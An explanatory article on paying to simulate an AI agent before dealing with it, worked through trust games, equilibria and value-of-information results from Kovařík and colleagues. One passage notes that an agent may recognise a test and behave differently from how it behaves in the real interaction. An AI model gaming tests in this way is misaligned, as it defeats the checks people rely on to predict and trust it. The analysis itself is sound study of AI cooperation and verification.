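# Paying to predict an AI agent in games, and when it raises social welfare

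## What it means to pay to predict an AI agent

In game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each party's result depends on what the others choose, simulation is any costly way of learning what another party will do before dealing with it. The idea applies especially to AI agents, programs that act for a person or company in tasks such as trading, bargaining or managing money, because someone may be able to run a copy of the agent or hire an expert to read its code before deciding whether to deal with it. Such a check can make possible a deal that neither side would otherwise have risked, but it can also shift gains from one side to the other or spoil a deal that would have worked.

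### The trust game

Bob has an AI agent that approaches Alice with an investment. If she lends it $100,000, the investment will earn a profit of $40,000. The agent can then cooperate, which means repaying the loan and splitting the profit evenly, or defect, which means keeping Alice's money. Alice can trust the agent or walk out, and she has to choose before she sees what it does. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, gave this game the following payoffs, in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first and Bob's second:

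| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A payoff is a number for how much an outcome is worth to a player. The players are Alice and Bob. Bob chooses which agent plays for him, so the agent's behaviour counts as his choice and its payoff counts as his.

Cooperation would give the players 40 in total, and both would prefer it to getting nothing. But if Alice trusts, Bob gets 100 from an agent that defects and only 20 from one that cooperates. If she walks out, he gets 0 whichever agent he has built. An agent that defects is therefore never worse for him, and it is much better if Alice trusts. Alice can work this out, so she walks out and gets 0 because trusting would give her −100.

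That argument deals only with agents that always do the same thing, and Bob could also send one that randomises. A mixed strategy is a choice among actions made at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability q and defects otherwise. If Alice trusts it, her average payoff is

20q − 100(1 − q) = 120q − 100,

which is above zero only when q is above 5/6, or about 83%. The bar is high because a betrayal costs her five times what cooperation earns her.

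A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Alice's best response to an agent that cooperates 90% of the time is to trust it, which gains her 8 on average. If the agent cooperates 80% of the time, her best response is to walk out, since she would lose 4 on average by trusting. She is indifferent between the two if it cooperates exactly 5/6 of the time.

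In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose the trust game had an equilibrium in which Alice trusts with some probability p greater than zero. Bob would earn 20p on average by sending an agent that always cooperates and 100p by sending one that always defects, so he would send the defector. But Alice would then do best never to trust, which contradicts the assumption that p is above zero. So Alice walks out for certain in every equilibrium. Bob's choice then has no effect on his payoff, and Alice has no reason to trust as long as q is at most 5/6. The game therefore has many equilibria, but both players get 0 in all of them.

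People do not always play this way. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the older laboratory version of the game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995. One player can send, say, $10, which is tripled to $30, and the other can then return any amount. By the reasoning above, no money should move, but human subjects generally send money in both directions. Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that they may worry about meeting their partner again or about what others will think of them, or may feel that keeping everything is wrong. Alice cannot count on any of these motives in a program that a stranger wrote for one deal.

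### Which outcomes count as better

An outcome is a strict Pareto improvement on another if both players do better in it. If Alice trusts Bob and he cooperates, each gains 20, which is a strict Pareto improvement on Alice walking out. If she trusts him and he defects, the outcome is not a strict Pareto improvement, because Bob gains 100 but Alice loses 100.

The Pareto test can't rank two outcomes when one player does better in the first and the other does better in the second. Ranking them requires a measure of social welfare, a single number for how well the players do overall. Kovařík and colleagues use several, including the sum of the two payoffs, their product, and the smaller of the two. The table applies these measures to the trust game and to an invented variant in which Bob's agent cooperates but gives Alice only a quarter of the profit.

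| Outcome | Alice, Bob | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, even split | 20, 20 | 40 | 400 | 20 |
| Trust, uneven split | 10, 30 | 40 | 300 | 10 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust, agent defects | −100, 100 | 0 | −10,000 | −100 |

The sum of the payoffs doesn't depend on who gets what. It is the same for the two splits, and it is no lower when Alice's savings are stolen than when no deal happens, because in these payoffs the theft only moves money from one player to the other. For a given total, the product is higher when the division is more even, but it makes sense only when no payoff is negative, because two losses multiply to a positive number. The minimum is the payoff of the player who does worse, so it leaves out anything the other player gains.

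Honest cooperation scores higher than walking out on all three measures, so the choice of measure doesn't matter when prediction moves Alice and Bob from walking out to cooperating honestly. It matters when prediction helps one of them at the other's expense. Below, social welfare means the sum unless stated otherwise.

### Commitment

Bob would be better off if he were unable to defect. If he used an agent that could only cooperate, and Alice knew this, he would earn 20. Because he is free to defect, she stays away and he earns nothing.

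Alice has no reason to believe a promise from Bob, because if she did, he could make 100 by breaking it. He needs to make a commitment instead, by fixing his strategy first in a way that Alice can see and rely on. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe that the party making it will follow through, and lists treaties, economic policies and contracts as areas where this kind of trust is essential and hard to establish. The survey also warns that the power to commit makes extortion easier.

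The standard model of commitment comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. He argued that when two firms compete in a market, a firm benefits if it can commit to how much it will produce (Sauerberg and Oesterheld 2024, *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*). In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy knowing that the other, the follower, will see it and play a best response.

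The trust game is easy to solve when Bob is the leader. If he visibly commits to defecting, Alice walks out and he gets 0. If he visibly commits to cooperating, she trusts him and he gets 20. So he commits to cooperating, and both end up 20 better off. The payoffs are the same as before, and the outcome changes only because Bob chooses first and Alice can see his choice.

Bob can do even better if he can commit to probabilities. If his agent cooperates exactly 5/6 of the time, Alice is indifferent between trusting and leaving. Models of this kind usually assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, and Bob could also make her prefer trusting by raising the probability very slightly. Alice therefore trusts, and Bob averages 20 × 5/6 + 100 × 1/6, or about 33. As in the previous version, commitment wins Alice's trust, but Bob now keeps the entire benefit because Alice averages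 0.

### Simulation as commitment that the other side pays for

In the simulation game, Bob, the simulated player, first chooses an agent. Alice, the simulator, does not see which one he chose, whereas a Stackelberg follower sees the leader's choice automatically. Alice can trust the agent blindly, walk out, or pay a simulation cost c for a prediction of what it will do. If she pays, she plays a best response to the prediction and resolves any tie in Bob's favour. Neither player controls c.

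Kovařík and colleagues set the cost in their example at $2,000, so c = 2. If Alice pays and learns that the agent will cooperate, she trusts it and ends up with 18 after the fee, while Bob gets the full 20. If she learns that it will defect, she walks out and ends up with −2 because she still pays the fee, and Bob gets 0.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) had already explained in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* how this relates to Stackelberg's model. One player pays to have the other commit, and the player who commits does not know whether anyone is looking, because the observer decides how often to look. Bob's choice of agent is a commitment in that he cannot change it afterwards, but it influences Alice only if she has paid to look at it.

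Each of them therefore has to guess what the other will do. If Bob were certain that Alice would pay, he would be in the position of a Stackelberg leader and would send a cooperative agent. If he were certain that she would trust without paying, he would send one that steals. Alice wastes the fee if she could have trusted the agent anyway, but spends it well if the agent would have robbed her. The setting also requires that Bob's agent cannot exploit the check. In the 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues assume that the agent either never learns that Alice has simulated it or cannot react to this.

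Economists studied this structure before anyone applied it to AI. In *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, Vardy (2004) examined how much commitment is worth to a leader when the follower has to pay to see the leader's move. Philosophers study two related puzzles. In Newcomb's problem, you must make a choice that someone has already predicted. In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the driver foresees that the traveller will pay once they reach town. Bob is in nearly the same position as the hitchhiker. But philosophers normally take the predictor's behaviour as given and debate what the predicted person should do, whereas Alice has interests of her own and may decide that predicting is not worth the money.

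### Why an AI agent could be predictable, and why prediction still costs something

People give each other only partial evidence of what they intend. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists tone of voice, body language and facial expression, along with costlier devices that make commitments believable, such as contracts, treaties and audits. Firms are hardly easier to predict, because people make their decisions and nobody can copy a board of directors to rehearse a negotiation with the copy.

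Software's source code determines how it behaves, so if Alice has access to the code, she can inspect it and reason about it. People also routinely copy software, and a copy can run in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where its actions have no outside effects. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of a financial regulator that wants to outlaw a harmful trading strategy that is hard to detect on a live exchange. The regulator could run copies of the trading agents in a simulated exchange and watch them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that agents able to read one another's code can make commitments in ways that humans cannot, and that experiments on AI agents are cheaper and can be larger than experiments on people.

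Alice may have an agent's code and still not understand it. Most current agents run on large language models, which, as Hadfield and Koh point out, have hundreds of billions of parameters and work in ways that are still largely mysterious. Alice will probably learn more about such an agent from a trial run than from reading its files. She may not have the files anyway. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that access is usually partial, as when outsiders can query a deployed model but cannot see its internal weights. A trial run, however, is useful only to the extent that it resembles the actual deal. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that an agent can undermine this resemblance by recognising the test and behaving differently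 afterwards.

Predicting an AI agent takes effort, so the model includes a cost for it. Alice may have to hire a programmer, build a sandbox that looks like the real situation, or buy computing time. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), the cost of monitoring an AI agent depends on how powerful the simulating party is and what auditing arrangements exist.

The prices of standard agent tests give a rough idea of what Alice might pay. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of roughly $800 in access fees to run one agent through eight common benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports several hundred dollars for one pass through a single set of software tasks, and more than $2,200 for the most expensive model on a harder set. Alice's bill could be much higher or lower, because these tests measure how well an agent performs general tasks, and she wants to know whether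 one particular agent will rob her. A fee of this size would be small compared with the $20,000 she stands to gain, but not worth paying for a $50 purchase.

### The question, and how to go about answering it

The 2023 paper examines whether people would play more cooperatively if one of them could pay to simulate the other, whether this would hold in every game or sometimes backfire, and how hard the resulting games are to solve. The 2024 paper examines where and how the predictability of AI agents can improve social welfare. It makes the weaker assumption that the simulator learns only the probability of each action an agent might take, not which action the agent will take.

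Kovařík and colleagues chose a demanding main test for whether simulation helps. For every positive simulation cost below some threshold, the simulation game must have an equilibrium in which both players do strictly better than in any equilibrium of the base game, which is the same interaction without prediction. In the trust game, Alice and Bob must both end up above 0 after subtracting what Alice spends on predictions. Passing the test shows that a better equilibrium exists, but not that the players will reach it, since there may also be worse equilibria.

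Anyone deciding whether to allow prediction in a real interaction, such as a marketplace operator, a regulator or Bob himself, can use the same method. They first write down the base game, with every action open to each side and a payoff for every outcome, and find its equilibria. They then establish what a prediction would reveal and what it would cost, add the option of paying for it, and solve the game again. They compare the two sets of equilibria player by player before adding up payoffs, because the total can rise while one player ends up worse off. If the cost is adjustable, they look for the level that gives the best result. They also check the assumptions against the actual agent, especially that the agent Alice tests is the one she will deal with and that it cannot tell the test from the real interaction. Finally, they consider whether another arrangement would work better, such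 as letting both sides predict each other or having one side promise a payment that depends on the outcome.

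## Working out the effect when the exact action can be predicted

The most informative prediction Alice could buy would tell her exactly what Bob's agent is about to do. This is called pure-strategy simulation. It reveals the action even if the agent chooses at random, as running a copy of the agent would if the copy drew the same random numbers as the original. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors at random. Alice would know its next move and win every game.

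Bob can randomise by building one agent that sometimes steals, or by picking at random between an honest agent and a thief. Alice's prediction reveals any theft in both cases, so only the overall probability d that the agent defects matters.

### Writing down the simulation game

The simulation game has the same payoff table as the base game, with one more row for Alice. If she simulates and Bob's agent takes action b, the payoffs are

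Alice: u₁(a\*, b) − c

Bob: u₂(a\*, b)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs of Alice and Bob in the base game, and a\* is Alice's best response to b. For the trust game the new table is:

| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 20 − c, 20 | −c, 0 |

One extra row is enough because Alice always plays a best response to what she learns. This assumption rules out threats she would not want to carry out. For example, she might threaten to reject any agent that keeps half the profit. But once she has found an agent that splits the profit evenly, she would lose 20 by walking away, so Bob has no reason to believe her. In the 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues make this assumption to keep a first analysis simple, and they acknowledge that it limits where the results apply. A large investor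 with a reputation for refusing such terms might get more out of Bob than the model allows.

The prediction is also never wrong. An earlier economics paper, *Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004), instead analysed games in which one player can buy noisy information about the other's decisions.

### Solving the trust game

Ideally Alice would always check and Bob would always send an honest agent. This is not an equilibrium, because Alice would save the fee by trusting Bob without checking, and if she never checked, Bob would do better by sending a thief. So if Alice ever checks in equilibrium, both players have to randomise.

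Suppose that Alice simulates with probability s and otherwise trusts blindly. An honest agent earns Bob 20 in both cases. A thief earns him 100 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, which averages 100(1 − s). Bob randomises only if the two agents earn him the same, so

100(1 − s) = 20, which gives s = 4/5.

Alice therefore trusts blindly one time in five and simulates four times in five.

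The same reasoning applied to Alice fixes how often Bob defects. Blind trust earns her 20(1 − d) − 100d on average. Simulating earns her 20(1 − d) − c, because she accepts every honest agent, turns away every thief and pays the fee each time. The two are equal when

100d = c, which gives d = c/100.

At c = 2, Bob's agent defects 2% of the time. Alice then averages 17.6 whether she simulates or trusts blindly, more than the 0 she would get by walking out. Bob averages 20. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium.

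No other equilibrium involves prediction at this price. If Alice sometimes simulated, sometimes walked out and never trusted blindly, Bob would gain nothing by sending a thief, so he would always send an honest agent. Alice would then do better to trust it without paying to simulate. The old equilibrium in which she walks out without simulating remains, as long as Bob's agent cooperates no more than 10% of the time.

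In the equilibrium with prediction, four things can happen:

| Event | Probability | Alice, Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly, agent cooperates | 19.6% | 20, 20 | 40 |
| Alice trusts blindly, agent defects | 0.4% | −100, 100 | 0 |
| Alice simulates, agent cooperates | 78.4% | 18, 20 | 38 |
| Alice simulates, agent defects | 1.6% | −2, 0 | −2 |

The payoffs add up to 37.6 on average, compared with 40 if Bob could be relied on and 0 without prediction. The missing 2.4 has three causes:

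- Simulation fees cost 1.6, since Alice pays 2 in four cases out of five.
- Deals that she calls off after catching a thief cost 0.64, since each would have produced 40 with an honest agent.
- Successful betrayals cost 0.16, because the profit of 40 never arises.

Two thirds of the loss is therefore the cost of checking, and very little of it comes from betrayal. Alice bears the whole loss, since she gets 20 − 1.2c while Bob gets the 20 he would get if he could visibly commit to cooperating.

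Alice's payoff reaches zero when c is about 16.7, or $16,700. At that cost, Bob's agent would defect one time in six, and Alice would expect to gain nothing by trusting it without a prediction. At higher costs she prefers to walk out, and the equilibrium disappears. As a check, the same method reproduces the gains that Kovařík and colleagues report for the version in their 2023 paper, 16.25 for Alice and 25 for Bob. In that version, honest cooperation pays each side 25, theft pays Bob 150 and c = 7.

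### What a prediction is worth to Alice

The value of information is how much more Alice expects to earn, before the fee, by knowing the agent's action than by acting without that knowledge. Let π(b) be the probability that Bob's agent takes action b. Then

value of information = Σ π(b) · maxₐ u₁(a, b) − maxₐ Σ π(b) · u₁(a, b).

Alice chooses a separate best response to each action in the first term, but has to choose one response for all of them in the second.

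In the trust game, the first term is 20(1 − d), because Alice trusts honest agents and avoids thieves. The second is 20 − 120d if trusting without a prediction is better for her than walking out, and 0 otherwise. The value of information is therefore 100d as long as d is at most 1/6, and 20(1 − d) after that. It is zero if the agent always cooperates or always steals, because Alice then has nothing to learn. The value peaks at about 16.7, when d = 1/6. Whatever Bob does, a prediction is never worth more than that to her, which also explains why she stops buying at higher prices.

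Kovařík and colleagues prove that the value of information equals the simulation cost c in every equilibrium in which Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes does not. If a prediction were worth less than c, she would never buy one, and if it were worth more, she would always buy one because doing so would beat every other action.

If Bob's behaviour is held fixed, the predictions Alice buys save her exactly what they cost. Her gain of 17.6 over the base game comes from their effect on Bob, who sends an honest agent 98% of the time because she might predict what it will do.

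The same difficulty arises in games where a follower pays to see what a leader has done. Morgan and Várdy (2005) explain in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* that if the leader plays a pure strategy, the follower can work out the move for free and has no reason to look. The leader then has no influence, however small the cost of looking. They also describe Vardy's finding that, in games with finitely many actions, commitment loses its value in every equilibrium without randomising, but randomising restores that value if observation is cheap enough. In the trust game, Bob's 2% chance of defecting provides this randomness, and without it Alice would have no reason to check.

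The good outcome depends on a small, carefully chosen amount of theft, but Bob does not have to choose at random whether to steal. Alice faces the same odds in a market where two agents in every hundred are thieves and she cannot tell which. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that followers in real life are almost never certain what a leader has done, because they may doubt the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs. Any doubt that could change the follower's decision gives looking some value. On this view, the equilibrium is less fragile than it appears, though the exact figure of 2% still depends on both players calculating correctly.

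Randomising can fail when the leader chooses from a continuous range. In the contests that Morgan and Várdy study, two rivals, such as lobbying groups, put in effort to win a prize. For any given chance that the follower looks, the leader has a single best level of effort, so he never randomises. The follower then never pays to look, and commitment is worth nothing if looking has any positive cost. Morgan and Várdy (2013) reach the same conclusion for standard models of firms that compete on quantity or price, although commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational. The results below concern games with a finite list of actions, and may not apply to an agent that sets a price on a continuous scale.

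### The games in which cheap prediction helps both players

In the trust game, the only obstacle to a better outcome is that Alice can't rely on Bob. Kovařík and colleagues generalise this. A pure-commitment equilibrium is the outcome of a Stackelberg game in which Bob leads and can commit only to a single action, not to probabilities over actions. They call a game a generalised trust game if every pure-commitment equilibrium is better for both players than every Nash equilibrium of the base game. The trust game qualifies because Bob would commit to cooperating, and both would get 20 instead of 0.

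The prisoner's dilemma does not qualify, because each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If Alice learned that Bob's agent was going to cooperate, she would defect anyway, so Bob would gain nothing by committing to cooperate.

This difference matters for judging what prediction could do for current agents. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four one-off games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, and told them to maximise their own points. All the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected nearly every time. They then tried four ways of supporting cooperation, such as repeating the game or letting the players sign contracts. The paper mentions simulation as a natural addition but does not test it.

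They also set aside Stackelberg commitment, on the ground that defecting would remain the dominant action in all their games. That is right for the prisoner's dilemma but not for their trust game, which has these payoffs:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| Alice holds back | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Without commitment, Bob defects, Alice holds back, and each gets 4. If Bob visibly commits to cooperating, Alice trusts him because she earns 10 by trusting and only 6 by holding back, and Bob also gets 10. This is therefore a generalised trust game, so prediction can help if it costs little.

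The main theorem of the 2023 paper covers all such games, provided that whenever Alice has several equally good responses to an action, they all give Bob the same payoff. For every sufficiently low positive cost of simulation, the simulation game then has an equilibrium in which Alice sometimes simulates and both players do strictly better than in any equilibrium of the base game.

The proof constructs this equilibrium by following the steps of the trust game's solution. In the simplest case, Bob has one best commitment, b, and Alice has one best response to it, a. The pair (a, b) is the baseline. In the trust game, this means that Alice trusts and Bob cooperates.

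The baseline is better for both players than any equilibrium of the base game, so it cannot be an equilibrium, and one player must be able to gain by switching actions. Alice is already playing a best response, so that player must be Bob. Some other action d, the deviation, earns him more than b as long as Alice keeps playing a. In the trust game, the deviation is theft.

Alice would want to know about this deviation, because a is not her best response to d. If it were, Bob could have openly committed to d and earned more than he does from b, but b is his best commitment. Learning of the deviation lets Alice switch to a better response, which raises her payoff by a positive amount, L, and leaves Bob with less than he would have earned from b.

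It remains to find the probabilities. Let G be what Bob gains by deviating when Alice does not check, and let P be what he loses by it when she does. He is indifferent between b and d when Alice simulates with probability

s = G / (G + P).

Alice is indifferent between playing a and simulating when Bob deviates with probability c/L. In the trust game, G is 80, P is 20 and L is 100, so s is 4/5 and Bob defects with probability c/100, as before.

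As c falls towards zero, so does the probability that Bob deviates. His payoff stays at its baseline level, and Alice's approaches hers. Each player's baseline payoff is strictly higher than their payoff in any equilibrium of the base game, so both are still better off than without prediction when c is positive but small enough. At such low costs, Alice also has no reason to switch to a third action, because Bob almost always plays b, and a is her best response to b.

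In the trust game from *CoopEval*, G is 10, P is 6 and L is 4. If a prediction costs 0.4, Alice simulates Bob with probability 5/8 and Bob defects 10% of the time. She averages 9 and he averages 10, compared with 4 each without prediction. The theorem does not establish whether a language model would respond to the risk of a check in this way, which would have to be tested empirically.

### Choosing between several deviations

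Bob often has more than one way to cheat. Alice has to simulate often enough to deter the most tempting of them, and Kovařík and colleagues identify it with the attractiveness ratio:

r = G / P = (what Bob gains if Alice does not check) / (what he loses if she does).

Alice's probability of simulating is r/(1 + r), which rises with the ratio r. If she simulates just often enough to make Bob indifferent between honesty and the deviation with the highest ratio, every other deviation gives him a lower expected payoff than honesty.

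The most attractive deviation need not be the one with the largest prize. Consider an invented version of the trust game in which Bob's agent can also overcharge Alice, and Alice can also lend a smaller sum:

| | Agent cooperates | Agent overcharges | Agent steals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice lends the full sum | 20, 20 | −10, 50 | −100, 100 |
| Alice lends a little | 8, 8 | 2, 14 | −20, 20 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

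Without prediction, Bob would steal whatever Alice lent him, so she still walks out. If she simulates him and finds that he would steal, she also walks out, and the attractiveness ratio of stealing is 80/20 = 4. If she finds that he would overcharge, her best response is to lend a little, because she still earns 2. Bob then gets 14, which is 6 less than he would get from honesty. The ratio for overcharging is therefore 30/6 = 5, which is higher than the ratio for stealing, so in equilibrium Bob deviates by overcharging and never steals.

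Alice now simulates with probability 5/6. Detecting an overcharge saves her only 12, compared with 100 for a theft, so at c = 2 Bob overcharges with probability 2/12, or about 17% of the time. Alice averages 15 and Bob 20. Both are still far better off than without prediction, but Alice earns 2.6 less than in the original game, where theft was the only danger. Prediction suppresses petty cheating less effectively than outright theft because Alice gains less from catching it.

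Bob may also have several equally good commitments that call for different responses from Alice. Suppose his agent can cooperate through either of two payment platforms, and the deal falls through without loss if Alice prepares for the wrong one. If Bob picks a platform at random, Alice earns at most 10 on average by trusting him without simulating, but 18 by simulating at c = 2. She therefore always simulates, and because she would detect an agent that was going to steal, Bob always cooperates. This can be an equilibrium because simulating tells Alice something useful even when she is certain the agent is honest. The full proof of the theorem treats this as a separate case.

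### A recipe for small games

Baselines and deviations also describe equilibria outside the family of generalised trust games, with two changes. First, Bob's baseline action only has to be his best among the actions to which Alice's baseline action is a best response, not his best commitment overall. Second, there can be deviations that benefit Bob only if Alice checks, rather than only if she doesn't.

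Kovařík and colleagues use the example of two people who want to meet at a café. Suppose Alice gets 20 from meeting at either of two cafés, Bob gets 10 at the first and 20 at the second, and both get 0 if they miss each other. Suppose also that Alice goes to the first café unless she predicts that Bob will go to the second. Compared with going to the first café, going to the second gains Bob 10 if Alice predicts his choice and loses him 10 if she doesn't, so he is indifferent if she predicts half the time. Prediction does not improve on what the players could already achieve, because they could have met at the second café without it.

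To find the equilibria of a small game when prediction is cheap, proceed as follows:

1. For each of Bob's actions, mark Alice's best response. For each of Alice's actions, mark Bob's. A cell with both marks is an equilibrium of the base game, and it remains one when Alice can pay for predictions.
2. For each of Alice's actions a, list the actions of Bob to which a is her best response. Choose the one that pays Bob most, b. The pair (a, b) is a possible baseline.
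3. For each baseline, find the deviations that pay Bob more than b if Alice plays a and less if she best-responds to them. Keep the one with the highest attractiveness ratio. Do the same for deviations that pay him less if she plays a and more if she best-responds, with the ratio turned upside down.
4. For each baseline and deviation, find the probabilities at which Alice is indifferent between a and simulating and Bob is indifferent between b and the deviation.
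5. Check that neither player would do better with any other action at the actual cost. Discard the candidates that fail.

In the trust game, step 2 gives two possible baselines. In the first, Alice trusts and Bob cooperates. In the second, Alice walks out and Bob defects. The only deviation from the first baseline is theft, which leads to the equilibrium with payoffs of 17.6 and 20. The second has no suitable deviation, because an honest agent earns Bob at least as much as a thieving one when Alice walks out, and more when she simulates.

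Kovařík and colleagues prove that this procedure finds every equilibrium if the payoffs are generic and the cost of prediction is low enough. Generic payoffs contain no coincidences, such as two equal entries, and payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range are generic with probability one. The cost is low enough if it is below the lowest positive value at which the pattern of equilibria changes, which is about 16.7 in the trust game. Under these conditions, in every equilibrium either each player sticks to one action or both players mix exactly two, so an analyst doesn't have to consider more complicated mixtures.

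The time needed grows in proportion to the number of cells in the payoff table. If Alice and Bob have 100 actions each, the table has 10,000 cells. At most 200 combinations of baseline and deviation need checking, each against about 200 alternative actions, for a total of at most about 40,000 comparisons. Adding cheap prediction therefore makes a typical game easier to solve, since no known method for ordinary games finds even one equilibrium in a time that stays manageable as the table grows.

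Real interactions are often not generic, because many different choices lead to the same result. Even the trust game has a tie, since Bob gets 0 from either agent if Alice walks out. This tie only creates many equilibria in which she walks out, one for each probability of cooperation up to 10%, and the recipe still finds the equilibrium with prediction. Ties can make larger games much harder to analyze. Kovařík and colleagues build a trust game in which Alice and Bob then play another game if she trusts blindly and he defects. Solving the whole game requires solving that other game, which can be as hard as solving any game. They also prove that there is unlikely to be a fast method for deciding, in an arbitrary game, whether prediction adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as all the old ones. An analyst with a large table full of ties may do better to look first for a simpler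 game that captures the same conflict.

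## Working out the effect when only the probabilities can be predicted

Pure-strategy simulation assumes that a copy of Bob's agent draws the same random numbers as the original. Bob can prevent this by giving the agent a source of randomness that Alice cannot copy, such as a device that measures physical noise. Alice can then learn that the agent cooperates 90% of the time, but not whether it will cooperate with her. Kovařík and colleagues call this mixed-strategy simulation. They consider it arguably more realistic than exact prediction, though an analyst has to test whether a given AI agent can randomise in private.

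Predicting only the probabilities helps nobody in the trust game. It can help both players if Alice has a safer way of dealing with Bob, or if they also have to choose where to meet.

### What the prediction reveals

Suppose Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors for a stake of 1, and Bob sends an agent that plays each move with probability 1/3. With mixed-strategy simulation, Alice learns only those three probabilities, so she still wins as often as she loses.

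Now suppose Bob owns three simpler agents. One always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors, and he picks one at random. His moves are as random as before, but Alice can simulate the agent he picked and win every time. This works because Bob made his random choice before she ran the simulation, and the agent itself is deterministic.

The table shows what Alice wins on average, before any fee, in these two cases and in a third that combines them.

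| What Bob sends | No prediction | Probabilities predicted | Exact move predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random agent | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One of the three simple agents, chosen at random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The random agent 30% of the time, the rock agent 70% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

In the third case, Alice learns from mixed-strategy simulation which of two very different agents she faces, but the information has no value to her. Paper is a best response to both, so she would play it anyway.

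Bob's strategy is therefore a lottery over agents, and each agent has a mixed strategy of its own. If Alice simulates an agent σ, the payoffs are

Alice: u₁(a\*, σ) − c

Bob: u₂(a\*, σ)

Here u₁ and u₂ are averages over the agent's random actions, and a\* is Alice's best response to the agent's probabilities. As before, she breaks ties in Bob's favour. The formula for the value of information is the same as with exact prediction, except that agents replace actions.

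If Bob always sends the same agent, predicting it has no value to Alice, even if that agent behaves randomly. In equilibrium she already knows which agent to expect, so she would learn nothing more by simulating it. She pays for a prediction only if she is unsure which agent Bob has sent and would respond differently to different ones.

Every equilibrium of the base game therefore remains an equilibrium when Alice can buy mixed-strategy simulation at any positive cost. Mixed-strategy simulation can add new equilibria, but in the games below, the players can always end up where they would have been without it. Exact prediction, by contrast, can destroy an old equilibrium by making it worthwhile for Alice to pay for the prediction.

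### Why the benefit vanishes in the trust game

Suppose Bob is about to send an agent that always cooperates, and Alice is about to simulate it at a cost of 2. Bob could replace it with an agent that cooperates 99% of the time. Alice would still trust it, because she would gain 18.8 on average. Bob would earn slightly more. The same reasoning then applies to 98%, 97% and so on.

| Agent cooperates | Alice's average if she trusts | The same after the fee | Bob's average if she trusts |
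|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| 99% | 18.8 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| 85% | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| 83.3% | 0 | −2 | 33.3 |

At 85%, Alice only just recovers her fee. One might expect Bob to stop there, since she would regret simulating anything worse. But by the time she decides whether to trust the agent, she has already paid. The fee is a sunk cost, which she loses whether she trusts or walks out, so she compares only what she would get from now on. An agent that cooperates 84% of the time still offers her 0.8 on average, and walking out offers her nothing. Bob can therefore go down to 100/120, or 83.3%, where she is indifferent. (The paper prints 83.5%.)

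Alice can foresee all this, so she does not simulate if doing so would lead to an agent that leaves her with nothing, because she could not earn back the fee.

The argument also rules out more complicated lotteries. Suppose Alice simulated with some positive probability in equilibrium. Of the agents she would trust after simulating them, the one that cooperates exactly 5/6 of the time earns Bob the most. Of those she would reject, none earns him more than an agent that always steals, since a rejected agent can profit only when Alice trusts it without simulating. Bob would therefore send only agents that earn her nothing on average, even if she responds to each as well as possible. Simulating would then earn her −c, so she would do better to walk out. Without simulation, the game reduces to the base game, in which she walks out for certain.

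The size of the fee does not affect this result. Whether it is $2,000 or one cent, Alice never simulates and both players get 0. With exact prediction and a fee of c = 2, they averaged 17.6 and 20. Refusing agents that leave her exactly indifferent would not help Alice either, because Bob would then offer only a tiny improvement, which still would not cover her fee.

Being able to adjust his agent's probabilities would help Bob if Alice could see them without paying. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that a leader who commits to probabilities does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves. The best commitment often makes the follower indifferent between actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which one action is better for the leader whatever the follower does,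 yet the leader does best by visibly committing to play it only half the time. This commitment raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3.5 and leaves the follower indifferent.

An indifferent follower has no gain from which to pay for looking. This obstacle differs from the one in Morgan and Várdy's *The Fragility of Commitment*, where the follower has nothing to learn by looking. Bob could keep Alice uncertain by sometimes sending a thief, but she still couldn't cover the cost of looking, because she would gain nothing from the agents she accepts.

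This hurts Bob as much as it does Alice. If all his agents were deterministic, mixed-strategy simulation would reveal exactly what they would do, and he would average 20. He would therefore gain by giving up private randomness, for example by letting Alice see the random numbers his agent will use, provided she could be sure it used no others.

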